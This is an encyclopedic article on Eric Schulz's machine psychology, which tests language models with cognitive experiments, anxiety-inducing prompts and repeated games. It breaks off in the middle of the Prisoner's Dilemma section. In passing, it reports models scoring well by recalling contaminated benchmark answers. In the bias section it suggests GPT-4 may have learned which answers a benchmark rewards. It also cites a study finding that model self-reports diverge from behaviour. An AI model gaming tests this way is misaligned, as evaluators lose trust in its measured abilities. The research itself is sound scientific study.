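# Eric Schulz and the cognitive psychology of large language models

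## Who Eric Schulz is and why he tests language models as psychologists test people

Eric Schulz is a cognitive scientist who studies AI models with behavioural experiments like those psychologists use on people, a field he and his colleagues call machine psychology. He directs the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich, a German centre for health research, and is Professor of Machine Psychology at the Technical University of Munich. His doctorate at University College London, completed in 2017, treated generalisation as function learning, which is how someone who has seen a few points on a curve guesses the rest. According to Helmholtz Munich's profile, *Dr. Eric Schulz*, he then worked at Harvard with Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum, led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen from 2019, and moved to Munich in December 2023.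 With Marcel Binz, Julian Coda-Forno, Elif Akata and others, he gives psychological tests to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The group has given classic reasoning problems to OpenAI's GPT-3, given models anxious texts before a task, had models play repeated games, and trained a model named Centaur to predict what people choose in experiments.

### How a language model is trained, and how one questions it

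An LLM is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. In training, as *Language models and psychological sciences* describes it, the network predicts the hidden next word in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the correct word more probable. Nobody has to label the examples, because the correct word is already in the text. Binz and Schulz (2023) report in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of words.

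A person uses the finished model by writing a prompt, the text the model responds to. The software picks a likely continuation, adds it to the prompt and repeats this until the answer is complete. Researchers can therefore use a question from a psychology experiment as a prompt with almost no changes.

Most current models go through further training. Fine-tuning uses a narrower set of data, such as examples of instructions and good replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. These stages matter to psychologists because a chatbot's replies reflect its raters' preferences as well as the text it learned from, and a finding about a model tested before these stages may not hold for the chatbot built on it.

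In a behavioural experiment, a researcher sets a task, changes one feature of it while holding the rest fixed, and records what the participants do. In *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, Schulz and Dayan (2020) retell a study of chicks that shows why changing one feature is useful. A chick that walks up to a cup of food may have learned that walking brings food, or it may simply approach food by default, and in a farmyard both explanations predict the same behaviour. The experimenter built an apparatus that moved the cup away at twice the chick's speed when the chick approached and brought it closer when the chick backed away. A chick that learned from consequences should back away. The chicks went for the food anyway, which suggests that they approach food by default.

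### Whether a model solves a task, and how

Computer scientists usually judge a model by its score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Binz and Schulz objected that by 2023 the newest models already scored above the human level on most standard benchmarks, so researchers learned little from another high score. More important to them, a score shows whether a model answered correctly but not how it reached the answer. Psychologists designed many of their experiments to expose particular biases or to distinguish between different ways of solving the same task, and Binz and Schulz wanted to apply this approach to language models.

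A system can score very well on a test by using the wrong method. Schulz and Dayan repeat a story, which they admit may be apocryphal, about researchers in the 1960s who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and those of empty forest from sunny ones, so the network learned to recognize the weather instead. They also cite firmer evidence from Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, who examined systems that turn sentences into numerical representations. These systems often classed one sentence as the negation of another merely because it had an extra word. This rule mostly worked in the training data, where the extra word was usually "not".

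Binz and Schulz use the example of a horse called Clever Hans. By their account, sixteen leading academics of the Prussian Academy of Sciences signed a statement in 1904 that Hans could solve mathematical problems at a human level. Oskar Pfungst then showed by systematic tests that the horse was reacting to the people who watched him. More sums of the usual kind would never have revealed this, but Hans did badly when the person asking did not know the answer. An LLM has no faces to watch, but its training text may well include a famous puzzle together with the solution. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let the model recall a right answer that a reader assumes it reached by reasoning.

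The case also rests on people being opaque. Binz and Schulz call the human mind a "notoriously impenetrable algorithm", and psychologists have spent more than a century inferring its workings from what people do. The parallel is loose, because researchers can read and alter any weight in a network, which nobody can do to a participant's brain. Schulz has co-written work of that kind, including a 2025 paper on interpreting the internal activity of networks, so he evidently does not regard behaviour as the only way to study them.

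Another difficulty is that an experiment can distinguish only between explanations its designer had in mind. If a person's choices fit one of two strategies, a large body of other research on people supports the assumption that those two were the serious candidates. There is no such support for an LLM, and a process unlike human thinking could produce the same pattern in the data.

### A psychiatry for computers

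Schulz had argued for a broader version of this idea in 2020, with the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. They started from computational psychiatry, a young field that explains mental disorders by asking what decision problem a brain faces and where its method of solving it fails. To act perfectly, an agent would have to infer the state of the world, predict the long-run value of each possible action and take the best one. Neither a brain nor a computer can do the full calculation in a complicated and changing environment, so both must take shortcuts, which work in some situations and fail in others. Schulz and Dayan reasoned that since these failures come from the difficulty of the problem, machines should fail in the same ways.

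They sorted the failures under three headings taken from earlier work on psychiatry:

- *The wrong problem.* The agent pursues a goal that leads to harm. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that has the task of maximising paperclips and turns the Earth into factories. The human counterpart they suggest is an anxious person who is solving the problem of avoiding every catastrophe.
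- *The wrong environment.* The agent has adapted to conditions that no longer hold. A child who grows up where promised rewards fail to arrive does well to take what is on offer now. Moved to a reliable home, the same child may never wait long enough to discover that waiting pays.
- *The wrong solution.* The goal is right and the approximation is bad. An agent can repeat whatever brought reward before, or it can choose by means of a learned picture of how actions lead to outcomes, which is called model-based learning. Repetition is quick and rigid, model-based choice flexible and slow, and research has linked several psychiatric conditions to leaning too far towards one of them.

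Schulz and Dayan also imagined a diagnostic manual for computers, modelled on the one psychiatrists use. Some entries would have no close human equivalent. Trading programs that shut down when they detect a sharp rise in buying and selling can make a market swing worse, and a computer's mistake can spread faster and further than any person's. Schulz and Dayan called rewriting millions of weights by hand "a fool's errand". As treatment, they suggested that a computational psychiatrist change the experience a system learns from, or reset the few quantities that govern how much it explores or how fast it forgets.

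The article is a proposal and contains no experiments. Its authors deliberately left out emotions and conceded that computational psychiatry was at a very early stage. Language models were not the article's main subject, but Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to them in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*.

### The programme and its cautions

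Thilo Hagendorff, Dasgupta, Binz, Schulz and others make the general case for the field in *Machine Psychology* (2023). They have revised the paper several times, and it appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in 2026. They ask researchers to start with a hypothesis about how a model behaves, design tests that could refute it, and add controls, as an experimental psychologist would. In one passage, they suggest that such tests could help with AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

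Much of the paper's value lies in its warnings. One is about contamination, which occurs when test problems appear in a model's training data. The usual remedy is to write new problems or generate them with a program. Models are also sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so a result from a single phrasing may reflect only that phrasing. Many early studies used only a handful of items. Questionnaires are especially hard to interpret, because a person who ticks "I often feel tense" has some access to the tension, whereas a model may only be continuing the text as people tend to write it. The paper also distinguishes competence from performance. A model may fail because the question suited it badly, just as a child may fail an arithmetic test because of a limited vocabulary. Words such as "believes" or "prefers" are harmless as shorthand but can imply claims about inner life that the data do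 not support.

Binz and Schulz asked whether GPT-3 should count as one subject or many, since it is a single model that learned to imitate the writing of many people, and they left the question open. This matters in practice because the statistics of an ordinary experiment assume a sample of separate individuals, and a thousand answers from one model do not come from a thousand people.

Outside critics have raised the same concern. In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues point out that psychologists took decades to establish what makes a test reliable and valid for humans, and call for comparable standards before anyone gives such tests to LLMs. The objection is strongest against personality and symptom questionnaires. It is weaker against choice tasks in which the experimenter can compute the best answer, but even then researchers must show that the task measures the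 same thing in a model as in a person.

### What Schulz expects from the work

In a 2023 statement about a European Research Council grant of 1.5 million euros, Schulz said his group would follow how decision-making and reasoning change "from generation to generation" of models (Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *Research program aims to examine self-motivated learning of Artificial Intelligence*). This is useful because results in the field become outdated quickly, as have some of his own remarks. In Helmholtz Munich's interview *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*, last updated in May 2024, he said that machines resemble people in their overconfidence and sudden insights but lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and often respond without planning ahead. *Machine Psychology* already notes that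 later models do better on theory-of-mind tests, and his remark about planning predates the models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

He has also moved some way from his earlier position on whether matching human cognition requires interacting with the world. The GPT-3 paper concluded that "actively interacting with the world will be crucial" for this. A year later, Schulz said his most surprising finding was that GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, was almost as accurate as people at predicting from pictures whether a tower of blocks would fall. He took this as a challenge to the belief that a learner needs physical interaction to grasp such things, though one task cannot settle the question.

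His main practical hope is to build a model for computational psychiatry that would use patient histories, genetic information and patterns of behaviour to find signatures of mental illness and predict which treatment will help which patient. In the 2024 interview he describes this as an aim and reports no clinical results. He does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI in the interview or the grant statement. He comes closest in his paper with Dayan, where they use the paperclip story to argue for designing goals carefully and write about controlling machines and minimising their harm.

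### Collaborator or tool

Schulz has also taken a position on how scientists should use LLMs. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) collects short position papers by four groups of researchers, along with their replies to one another. Schulz and five co-authors, including Binz, argued that working with an LLM is much like working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. They reasoned that assistants also make errors, plagiarise and sometimes fabricate, and that science has rules for dealing with this: check the work, acknowledge the help, and hold authors responsible for what they publish. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of their position paper from meeting notes.

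Their chief worry was reproducibility. While revising one of their own papers, they could no longer reproduce their original results, probably because the company that ran the model had changed it. In an experiment, this is like swapping the participants between two sessions. The group therefore relies on open-source models, which researchers can run on their own machines in a fixed version.

The linguist Emily Bender, with Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, rejected the comparison of an LLM to an assistant. They argued that an LLM models the distribution of word forms in text and has no access to the information a reader would take from it. They added that people judge fluent prose poorly because they can't help finding meaning in it. Unlike an assistant, they said, a tool can't answer for its mistakes or learn from them, and responsibility stays with whoever uses it. They expected small, purpose-built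 systems to beat LLMs at most scientific tasks. Schulz's group replied that describing LLMs as models of word forms leaves out what RLHF and instruction tuning add, and that scientists adopt LLMs because one general tool saves them from building and learning many special ones. General-purpose models have since become far stronger in mathematics and programming, which is evidence against the forecast about small systems. The point about responsibility does not depend on how capable the models are, and Schulz's group in effect accepts it by leaving all responsibility with the authors.

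In practice, the two groups are far apart on peer review. Schulz and his co-authors cite a study in which 57.4 per cent of researchers found GPT-4's comments on their papers helpful or very helpful. Bender's group thinks a reviewer who hands the job to an LLM has abandoned a duty. The study does not settle the disagreement, because it measured whether researchers liked the comments, not whether the comments caught what was wrong with the papers. Even so, both groups think science needs no new rules. Schulz's group thinks the existing norms cover LLMs well enough, while Bender's thinks those norms already forbid the uses it objects to.

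Gershman, Schulz's former mentor at Harvard, wrote with Matthew Botvinick that people should continue to choose what to study, and that human understanding should remain the goal of basic science. Schulz's group saw no need to reserve the choice of topics for people. They would let an AI system choose, within ethical and legal limits, if it had a record of picking fruitful topics.

One of Bender's objections bears directly on Schulz's research. Her group wrote that using LLMs as stand-ins for human subjects "amounts to fabricating data". This objection does not apply to the GPT-3 experiments, which study the model itself and do not present its answers as a person's. Centaur is a harder case because it is meant to predict people's behaviour. It was trained on real participants' choices, and researchers can check its predictions against more of them, but a scientist who reported its output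 as human behaviour without that check would be doing what Bender and her colleagues describe.

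## GPT-3 as a participant in reasoning and decision experiments

Binz and Schulz first gave GPT-3 famous puzzles from psychology. The results were hard to interpret, so they turned to longer tasks whose details were newly generated by a program. They used Davinci, the most powerful of the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered. For most tests they set the model's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero, so the same prompt would produce the same answer.

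### Twelve famous puzzles

The puzzles were vignettes, short imaginary situations that end in a question. Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was correct or if it was a mistake people commonly make. If a puzzle offered only those two answers, they added a third, wrong answer that people would be unlikely to choose. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve puzzles correctly, and all twelve of its answers were human-like.

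GPT-3's successes included Peter Wason's card selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the player must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. GPT-3 chose these cards, while most people choose A and 4. It did worse on a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer of ten cents for the ball, but the correct answer is five cents.

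Small changes to the problems undid this performance. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 turned over A and K. In another puzzle, 15 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 85 per cent are green, and the task is to judge the colour of a cab in an accident. GPT-3 got the original roughly right, which people often don't. But when Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that the cab was black, it answered 20 per cent. It also still answered that the ball cost ten cents when the prompt was changed to read that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, which is impossible. A person reading fast might miss that change but would be unlikely to miss the black cab.

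Contamination would explain the pattern, since a memorized answer of "A and 7" would not help GPT-3 once the cards were reordered. But a poor reasoner could also fail on the new order, so the edits don't prove that GPT-3 had memorized the answer. Still, they make a correct answer to the standard version weak evidence of reasoning.

Later work suggests that knowing an experiment and behaving like its participants are separate abilities. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce what people did in classic studies. Two models usually recognised the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who may return some of it, but neither reproduced people's behaviour. One of them reproduced the results of a different study without recognising it. Such tests tell us less about puzzles with a correct answer, which a model can solve by remembering the answer.

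The generated tasks avoid the most basic form of contamination, because the exact problems cannot have been in the training text, though papers describing the task's design may have been.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

The simplest generated task is a choice between two gambles with stated sums and probabilities. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 of these choices and measured its regret, which is the expected winnings of the better gamble minus those of the gamble it chose. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, did better than chance but worse than people. The three smaller versions did not beat chance.

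They also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people, comparing its answers to two matched problems for each. GPT-3 showed three of them: it chose differently when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains, it preferred certain outcomes to risky ones, and it gave more weight to a difference between two small probabilities than to an equal difference between two larger ones. It did not show the reflection effect, which is people's tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. (The paper reverses this definition.) It also did not share people's sensitivity to how a choice is divided into stages, or their tendency to treat the step from $10 to $20 as bigger than the step from $110 to $120.

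The matched problems follow one of the best-known papers in psychology, so contamination is a concern here too. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how probable something is, but less rational and more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

### Winning without exploring

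In the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues designed for people, the player has to learn how well two slot machines pay by trying them. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, giving each machine two tries in some games and splitting them three to one in others. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times, and knows in advance how many free choices there will be.

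With six choices left, it makes sense to try the less familiar machine, because whatever the player learns can pay off later. With one choice left there is no later. A player who picks the less familiar machine more often in long games than in short ones is therefore using directed exploration, as people do. Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 for this by fitting an equation to its first free choice in the games with uneven tries:

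$$p = \sigma(w_1 d + w_2 h + w_3 d h + b)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing the less familiar machine, $d$ is how much more that machine has paid on average so far, and $h$ is 1 in long games and 0 in short ones. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to the data. Directed exploration would make $w_2$ positive. For GPT-3, $w_2$ was −0.15 ± 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero.

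Yet GPT-3 did better than people, with a lower mean regret (2.72 against 3.24). Its advantage came early in the long games. People started worse but improved more, and by the last choice they were level with GPT-3 or slightly ahead. They probably started worse because they were exploring, and six choices gave them little time to benefit from what they learned. The total scores therefore put GPT-3 first without showing that it lacked people's exploration strategy.

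People also explore at random, choosing more erratically when enough turns remain to benefit from what they learn. Binz and Schulz credited GPT-3 with a rudimentary form of this because the payouts so far influenced its choices. That seems generous, since the payouts would also influence a player who never explored, and GPT-3 was no more erratic in long games than in short ones.

### A round of the two-step task

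The two-step task distinguishes model-based learning from model-free learning, in which the player simply repeats whatever was rewarded. In each round, the player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship lands on the chosen planet 70 per cent of the time and on the other 30 per cent. There the player trades with one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure.

Suppose a player takes the ship for planet X but lands on Y and gets treasure there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take the ship for X again, because that choice was followed by treasure. A model-based learner works out that Y is now worth visiting and switches to the ship for Y, which gets there seven times in ten, compared with three times in ten for the ship for X. If the alien on Y had given nothing, the two predictions would be reversed.

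Over 200 runs of twenty rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of ship after a rare landing that brought treasure, and more likely to repeat it after a rare landing that brought none. Both shifts fit model-based learning. People typically combine this with model-free learning, so GPT-3's behaviour was more purely model-based than theirs. Binz and Schulz then kept the probabilities but changed the cover story to a musician who travels by magic carpet and performs for genies. The first shift remained, but the second was no longer statistically significant.

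### Seeing and doing

GPT-3 did worst at reasoning about cause and effect. Binz and Schulz adapted an experiment by Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer in which people first see 20 observations of three variables and then learn how the variables are connected. In GPT-3's version, the variables were substances in wine casks. Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 either that substance A causes both B and C, or that B causes A, which causes C. They then asked it to imagine 20 new casks in which someone had either found B or added it, and to estimate how many would contain C.

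If A causes both B and C, finding B suggests that A is present, and therefore C as well, but adding B by hand provides no information about A. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this difference with the do-operator, which deletes every arrow pointing into a variable that someone has set. In the chain from B to A to C, no arrow points into B, so finding B or adding it should lead to the same estimate for C.

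GPT-3 got most of the common-cause version right, although it failed to lower its estimate of C when B was absent. But it gave the same answers for the chain, where people correctly stop distinguishing between finding and adding. It had evidently not used the explanation of what caused what, and Binz and Schulz concluded that its earlier correct answers were probably accidental.

### New wording, and the question of how many participants GPT-3 is

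Binz and Schulz repeated three of the four tasks with altered prompts to see whether the results depended on phrasing. They left out the causal task, so its result comes from a single cover story. On a sample of 2,500 gambles, GPT-3 beat chance and fell short of people with ten of twelve wordings. On the horizon task, it beat chance in all twelve versions and did better than people in eleven. Trivial details still affected its score, which was higher when the machines were named 1 and 2 instead of F and J.

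Changing the cover story could also change GPT-3's strategy. When the slot machines became investment funds, with the options still labelled F and J, GPT-3 favoured the option it had already seen more often, which is the opposite of directed exploration. Binz and Schulz suggested that caution might be sensible in finance because the stakes are high. The result also led them to ask whether a language model is one participant or many, since it may be drawing on how different people write about casinos and about investments.

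Binz and Schulz described their 3,200 games of the horizon task as data from ten participants. But all the games came from one model with its temperature set to zero, so small error margins show only that GPT-3 behaves consistently in games of this kind.

Binz and Schulz blamed passive learning for GPT-3's lack of exploration and its causal errors. People ask questions and try things out, whereas GPT-3 learned only by predicting words in text that others had written. Observation alone rarely reveals what would happen if one intervened. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing GPT-3 with a model that had learned by acting. They had firmer grounds for rejecting the idea that examples in a prompt merely cue a task the model has already learned, because a model cannot beat chance on machines with freshly drawn payouts without using the payouts in the prompt.

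### Two replies in the same journal

Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023), in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, called the study "an admirable first step" but regretted that it did not explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some problems and failed on others. They found this understandable, since psychologists still have far to go in explaining people. They also doubted that GPT-3 reasoned as a careful person would. Someone solving the card puzzle might try out different choices in working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind during thinking, and GPT-3 has no such component. This objection is fair for a model that answers at once, but weaker for recent models that write out intermediate steps and can refer back to them.

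Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, argued that researchers should look beyond human biases. In the University of Trento's *Interview with Massimo Stella*, Stella named two biases he considers characteristic of language models: overconfidence in their own statements and hallucination, the invention of content on topics they know little about. The focus on human biases is a real limit of the method, which tested for only six of them and scored every non-human mistake in the vignettes under a single leftover category. The black cab error belongs in that category, and no theory of human judgement explains it.

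### From one model to thirty-five

Schulz's group then extended the comparison to 35 models in *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), using seven experiments and ten measures of behavior that were separate from the models' scores. Models often scored well without using humanlike strategies. Of the seven prominent models the group examined most closely, all but one beat people at the horizon task, mainly by choosing options that had already given good rewards. In the two-step task, GPT-4 was much more model-based than people.

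Models with equal scores could also behave in opposite ways. In one experiment, players earn money by pumping up a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 scored the same, yet one avoided all risk and the other always risked everything. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that models with RLHF were closer to people, by about 12 per cent on a combined measure of distance, and that larger models were more model-based. When five of the models were told to step back and identify the relevant principles before answering, their average score for model-based behaviour more than doubled, so this trait depends on the prompt as well as the model. The group acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that these tasks predict what a model does elsewhere, as some of them do for people.

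### Looking inside a model

Shiffrin and Mitchell had asked for an explanation of how a model solves such tasks. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, a paper that Schulz co-wrote, looked for one in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3 70B. They had a specific candidate. Many learning algorithms depend on the temporal difference error, a measure of surprise:

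$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a) - Q(s, a)$$

$Q(s, a)$ is the value the learner expects from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After acting, the learner receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new situation $s'$, whose best expected value is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. If the outcome is better than expected, $\delta$ is positive and the learner raises its estimate.

Llama played a simplified two-step game without rare transitions. Its choices fitted a learner of this type better than one based only on immediate reward, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 compared with 2,864. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. When they switched it off, Llama played worse and less like the learning algorithm.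 Switching off an unrelated feature did not make its play less like the algorithm's.

This is stronger evidence than choices alone, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and the behaviour changed with it. However, the match is loose, since a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The experiment also leaves open whether GPT-3 really planned. Demircan and colleagues fitted a model-free algorithm but did not compare it with a model-based one, and they could hardly have told the two apart in a game without rare transitions.

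### Do newer models explore and reason about causes?

Models that reason at length before answering explore more than GPT-3 did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested such models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models reached human levels of directed exploration when choosing between two slot machines with fixed average payouts, but not when choosing among four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, where people adapted better.

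In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared people and language models on Little Alchemy 2, an open-ended game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average and GPT-4o found 35, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177. Like people, o1 favoured elements likely to lead to many others. However, lists of the game's recipes are easy to find online, so o1 may owe part of its lead to recipes it had memorised.

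These results weaken the claim that models cannot explore, but they don't cleanly test the passive-learning explanation, because reasoning models are trained partly by trial and error and no longer learn only from text. Models also still explore poorly in some tests. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes models that settled too rigidly on one of two options, even when neither was better, and raising the temperature did not fix this. *Seeking in Space* (2026), published in November, tests whether models can explore a space to answer questions about it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 when it chose its own path, only slightly better than the 70.1 it scored with views from a random walk and below the 85.6 it scored with views from a reference route.

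Causal reasoning has changed more. Recent tests involve two possible causes of one effect. If the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, an inference called explaining away. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3 made this inference at least partly, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students and found that most models explained away more strongly than people. The models also kept more closely to the stated causal links, whereas people allowed for unmentioned causes.

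This is close to a reversal, since GPT-3 had ignored the stated structure. Memorization is unlikely to explain it, because when Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings, most models still followed the stated links more strictly than people did. But the questions covered only inferences from observation, not the effects of intervening, and GPT-3 had failed to distinguish the two.

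## Changing the prompt or the partner: anxious texts and repeated games

A new cover story alone had changed GPT-3's strategy with the slot machines, and Schulz's group later designed experiments to study this kind of change. In one study they put an emotional text before a task, and in another they kept the rules of a game the same but changed the partner.

### Anxious texts and biased answers

The anxiety study began with the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA), a questionnaire designed for people. Respondents rate how often statements such as "I feel agonized over my problems" apply to them, on a four-point scale from "almost never" to "almost always". Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the 21 items on anxiety as a lasting trait to twelve LLMs. They shuffled the order of the answers, because an answer's position can affect how often models choose it, and reworded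 the items to guard against training-data contamination. Only six models answered consistently enough for their scores to be meaningful.

The first version of the study tested only GPT-3.5. The researchers asked the model to write about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, then placed the text before each question. For comparison, they had it write about something happy or, as a neutral text, about a fact it knew. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5's average answer was 2.53 after anxious texts, 2.03 after neutral ones and 1.77 after happy ones. In the final version, all six consistent models scored higher after anxious texts than after neutral ones.

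The study's more interesting test was whether a text about anxiety also changes answers on other subjects, since it is hardly surprising that such a text leads to more anxious answers. One item describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The description doesn't settle this, so the unbiased answer is that there is not enough information, and "the grandfather" is a biased answer.

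In a regression that compared each kind of text with no text, both anxious texts (coefficient 0.62) and neutral texts (0.71) raised the rate of biased answers. Higher anxiety scores added a small further effect (0.08, p = .02). Most of the increase therefore came from putting any text before the question. The first version reported a substantial increase in bias after anxious texts compared with neutral ones, but its bias test had no condition without a text, so it could not have shown the effect of adding any text.

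GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not show the link between anxiety scores and bias. The bias benchmark was in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 may have learned which answers score well, but this does not explain Claude-1's result.

The first version's title also claimed that anxiety increases exploration. GPT-3.5 played ten rounds with two slot machines, and it explored more and earned less after anxious texts than after happy ones. The final version's title no longer mentions exploration. The result came from one long-retired model, which is a poor basis for a general claim.

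### Calming texts

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), including Schulz, tried to reverse the effect in GPT-4. They used a different questionnaire, with 20 items about how a person feels at the moment and a total score between 20 and 80. With no text before the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored 30.8, which would count as low anxiety in a person. After first-person accounts of traumas such as a road accident or an ambush, the average rose to 67.8. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the average fell to 44.4, still well above the starting score. The most effective exercise was one that ChatGPT had written for chatbots. Neutral texts raised the score less than the trauma accounts did and lowered it less than the exercises did.

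Ben-Zion and colleagues stress that they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers. They also suggest that adding relaxation texts to conversations could reduce bias in mental health chatbots, but their experiment does not support this. They did not measure bias, and GPT-4 was one of the two models in which the earlier study had found no link between anxiety scores and bias. A simpler explanation for the scores is that GPT-4 had just been given a frightened narrator's story and may have answered items such as "I am tense" as that narrator would.

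### What a questionnaire score can show

A stable score shows that a model answers a set of questions consistently, and a shift in the score shows that a text can change those answers. Neither shows that the score predicts anything else the model does, and recent evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models actually do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers were highly reliable, but when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-reports. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

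*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality correlated weakly or even negatively with their behaviour, whereas in people the two are linked. The choice of questionnaire may be partly to blame. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that broad personality tests have limited power to predict behaviour in the first place, so narrower questions might predict it better. Coda-Forno and colleagues did measure anxiety scores and bias after the same texts, but the relation was still weak.

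A score also cannot show what is happening inside the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined this directly. They found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts such as desperation. These patterns follow the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model writes. The researchers use the term "functional emotions" but do not claim that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, questions even the word "functional" and asks what it would take for such states to function as emotions do in people. Similar patterns might explain why anxious texts changed the scores in the earlier studies, but those studies recorded only the models' answers.

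People are still tempted to misread the scores as diagnoses. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients before giving them psychiatric questionnaires. According to The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, all three reached the human cut-offs for several conditions at once, and Gemini scored 38 out of 50 on an autism scale with a threshold of 32. But clinicians set those cut-offs for people, and a long conversation about a model's fears and "developmental history" encourages it to play a patient, which was also the problem with the trauma narrator.

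Tests of what a model does after an emotional prompt avoid much of this. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* presented three models with patients who had an unruptured brain aneurysm and feared either that it would burst or that treatment would harm them. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85 per cent of replies to patients who feared a rupture and 40 per cent of replies to those who feared treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with 28 per cent for fear of a rupture and 48 per cent for fear of treatment. GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy in either case. Emotional wording still affects newer models, but one model's reaction is a poor predictor of another's.

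### Ten rounds with the same partner

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Lion Schulz and colleagues, 2025, with Eric Schulz as last author) changes the partner instead of the preceding text. Its method comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games that mathematicians have analysed. Each game has two players with two options each, and the points a player wins depend on both choices. Each prompt contained the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far, and the model then chose one option. The options had neutral names such as J and F.

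Akata and colleagues had five LLMs (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) play 1,224 ten-round games against one another and against copies of themselves. The games came from six families: win–win, biased, second-best, cyclic, unfair and the Prisoner's Dilemma family. In win–win games, one outcome is best for both players. In biased games, both gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. In second-best games, both do better if they settle for their second choice. Akata and colleagues scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have won if both players had acted entirely in its favour. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.992 in win–win games and 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but only 0.798 in biased games and 0.763 in second-best games. The score counts only a player's own points, so a model can do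 well in the Prisoner's Dilemma by making its partner worse off.

### Why GPT-4 did not forgive

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The study used these payoffs, with the player's own points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

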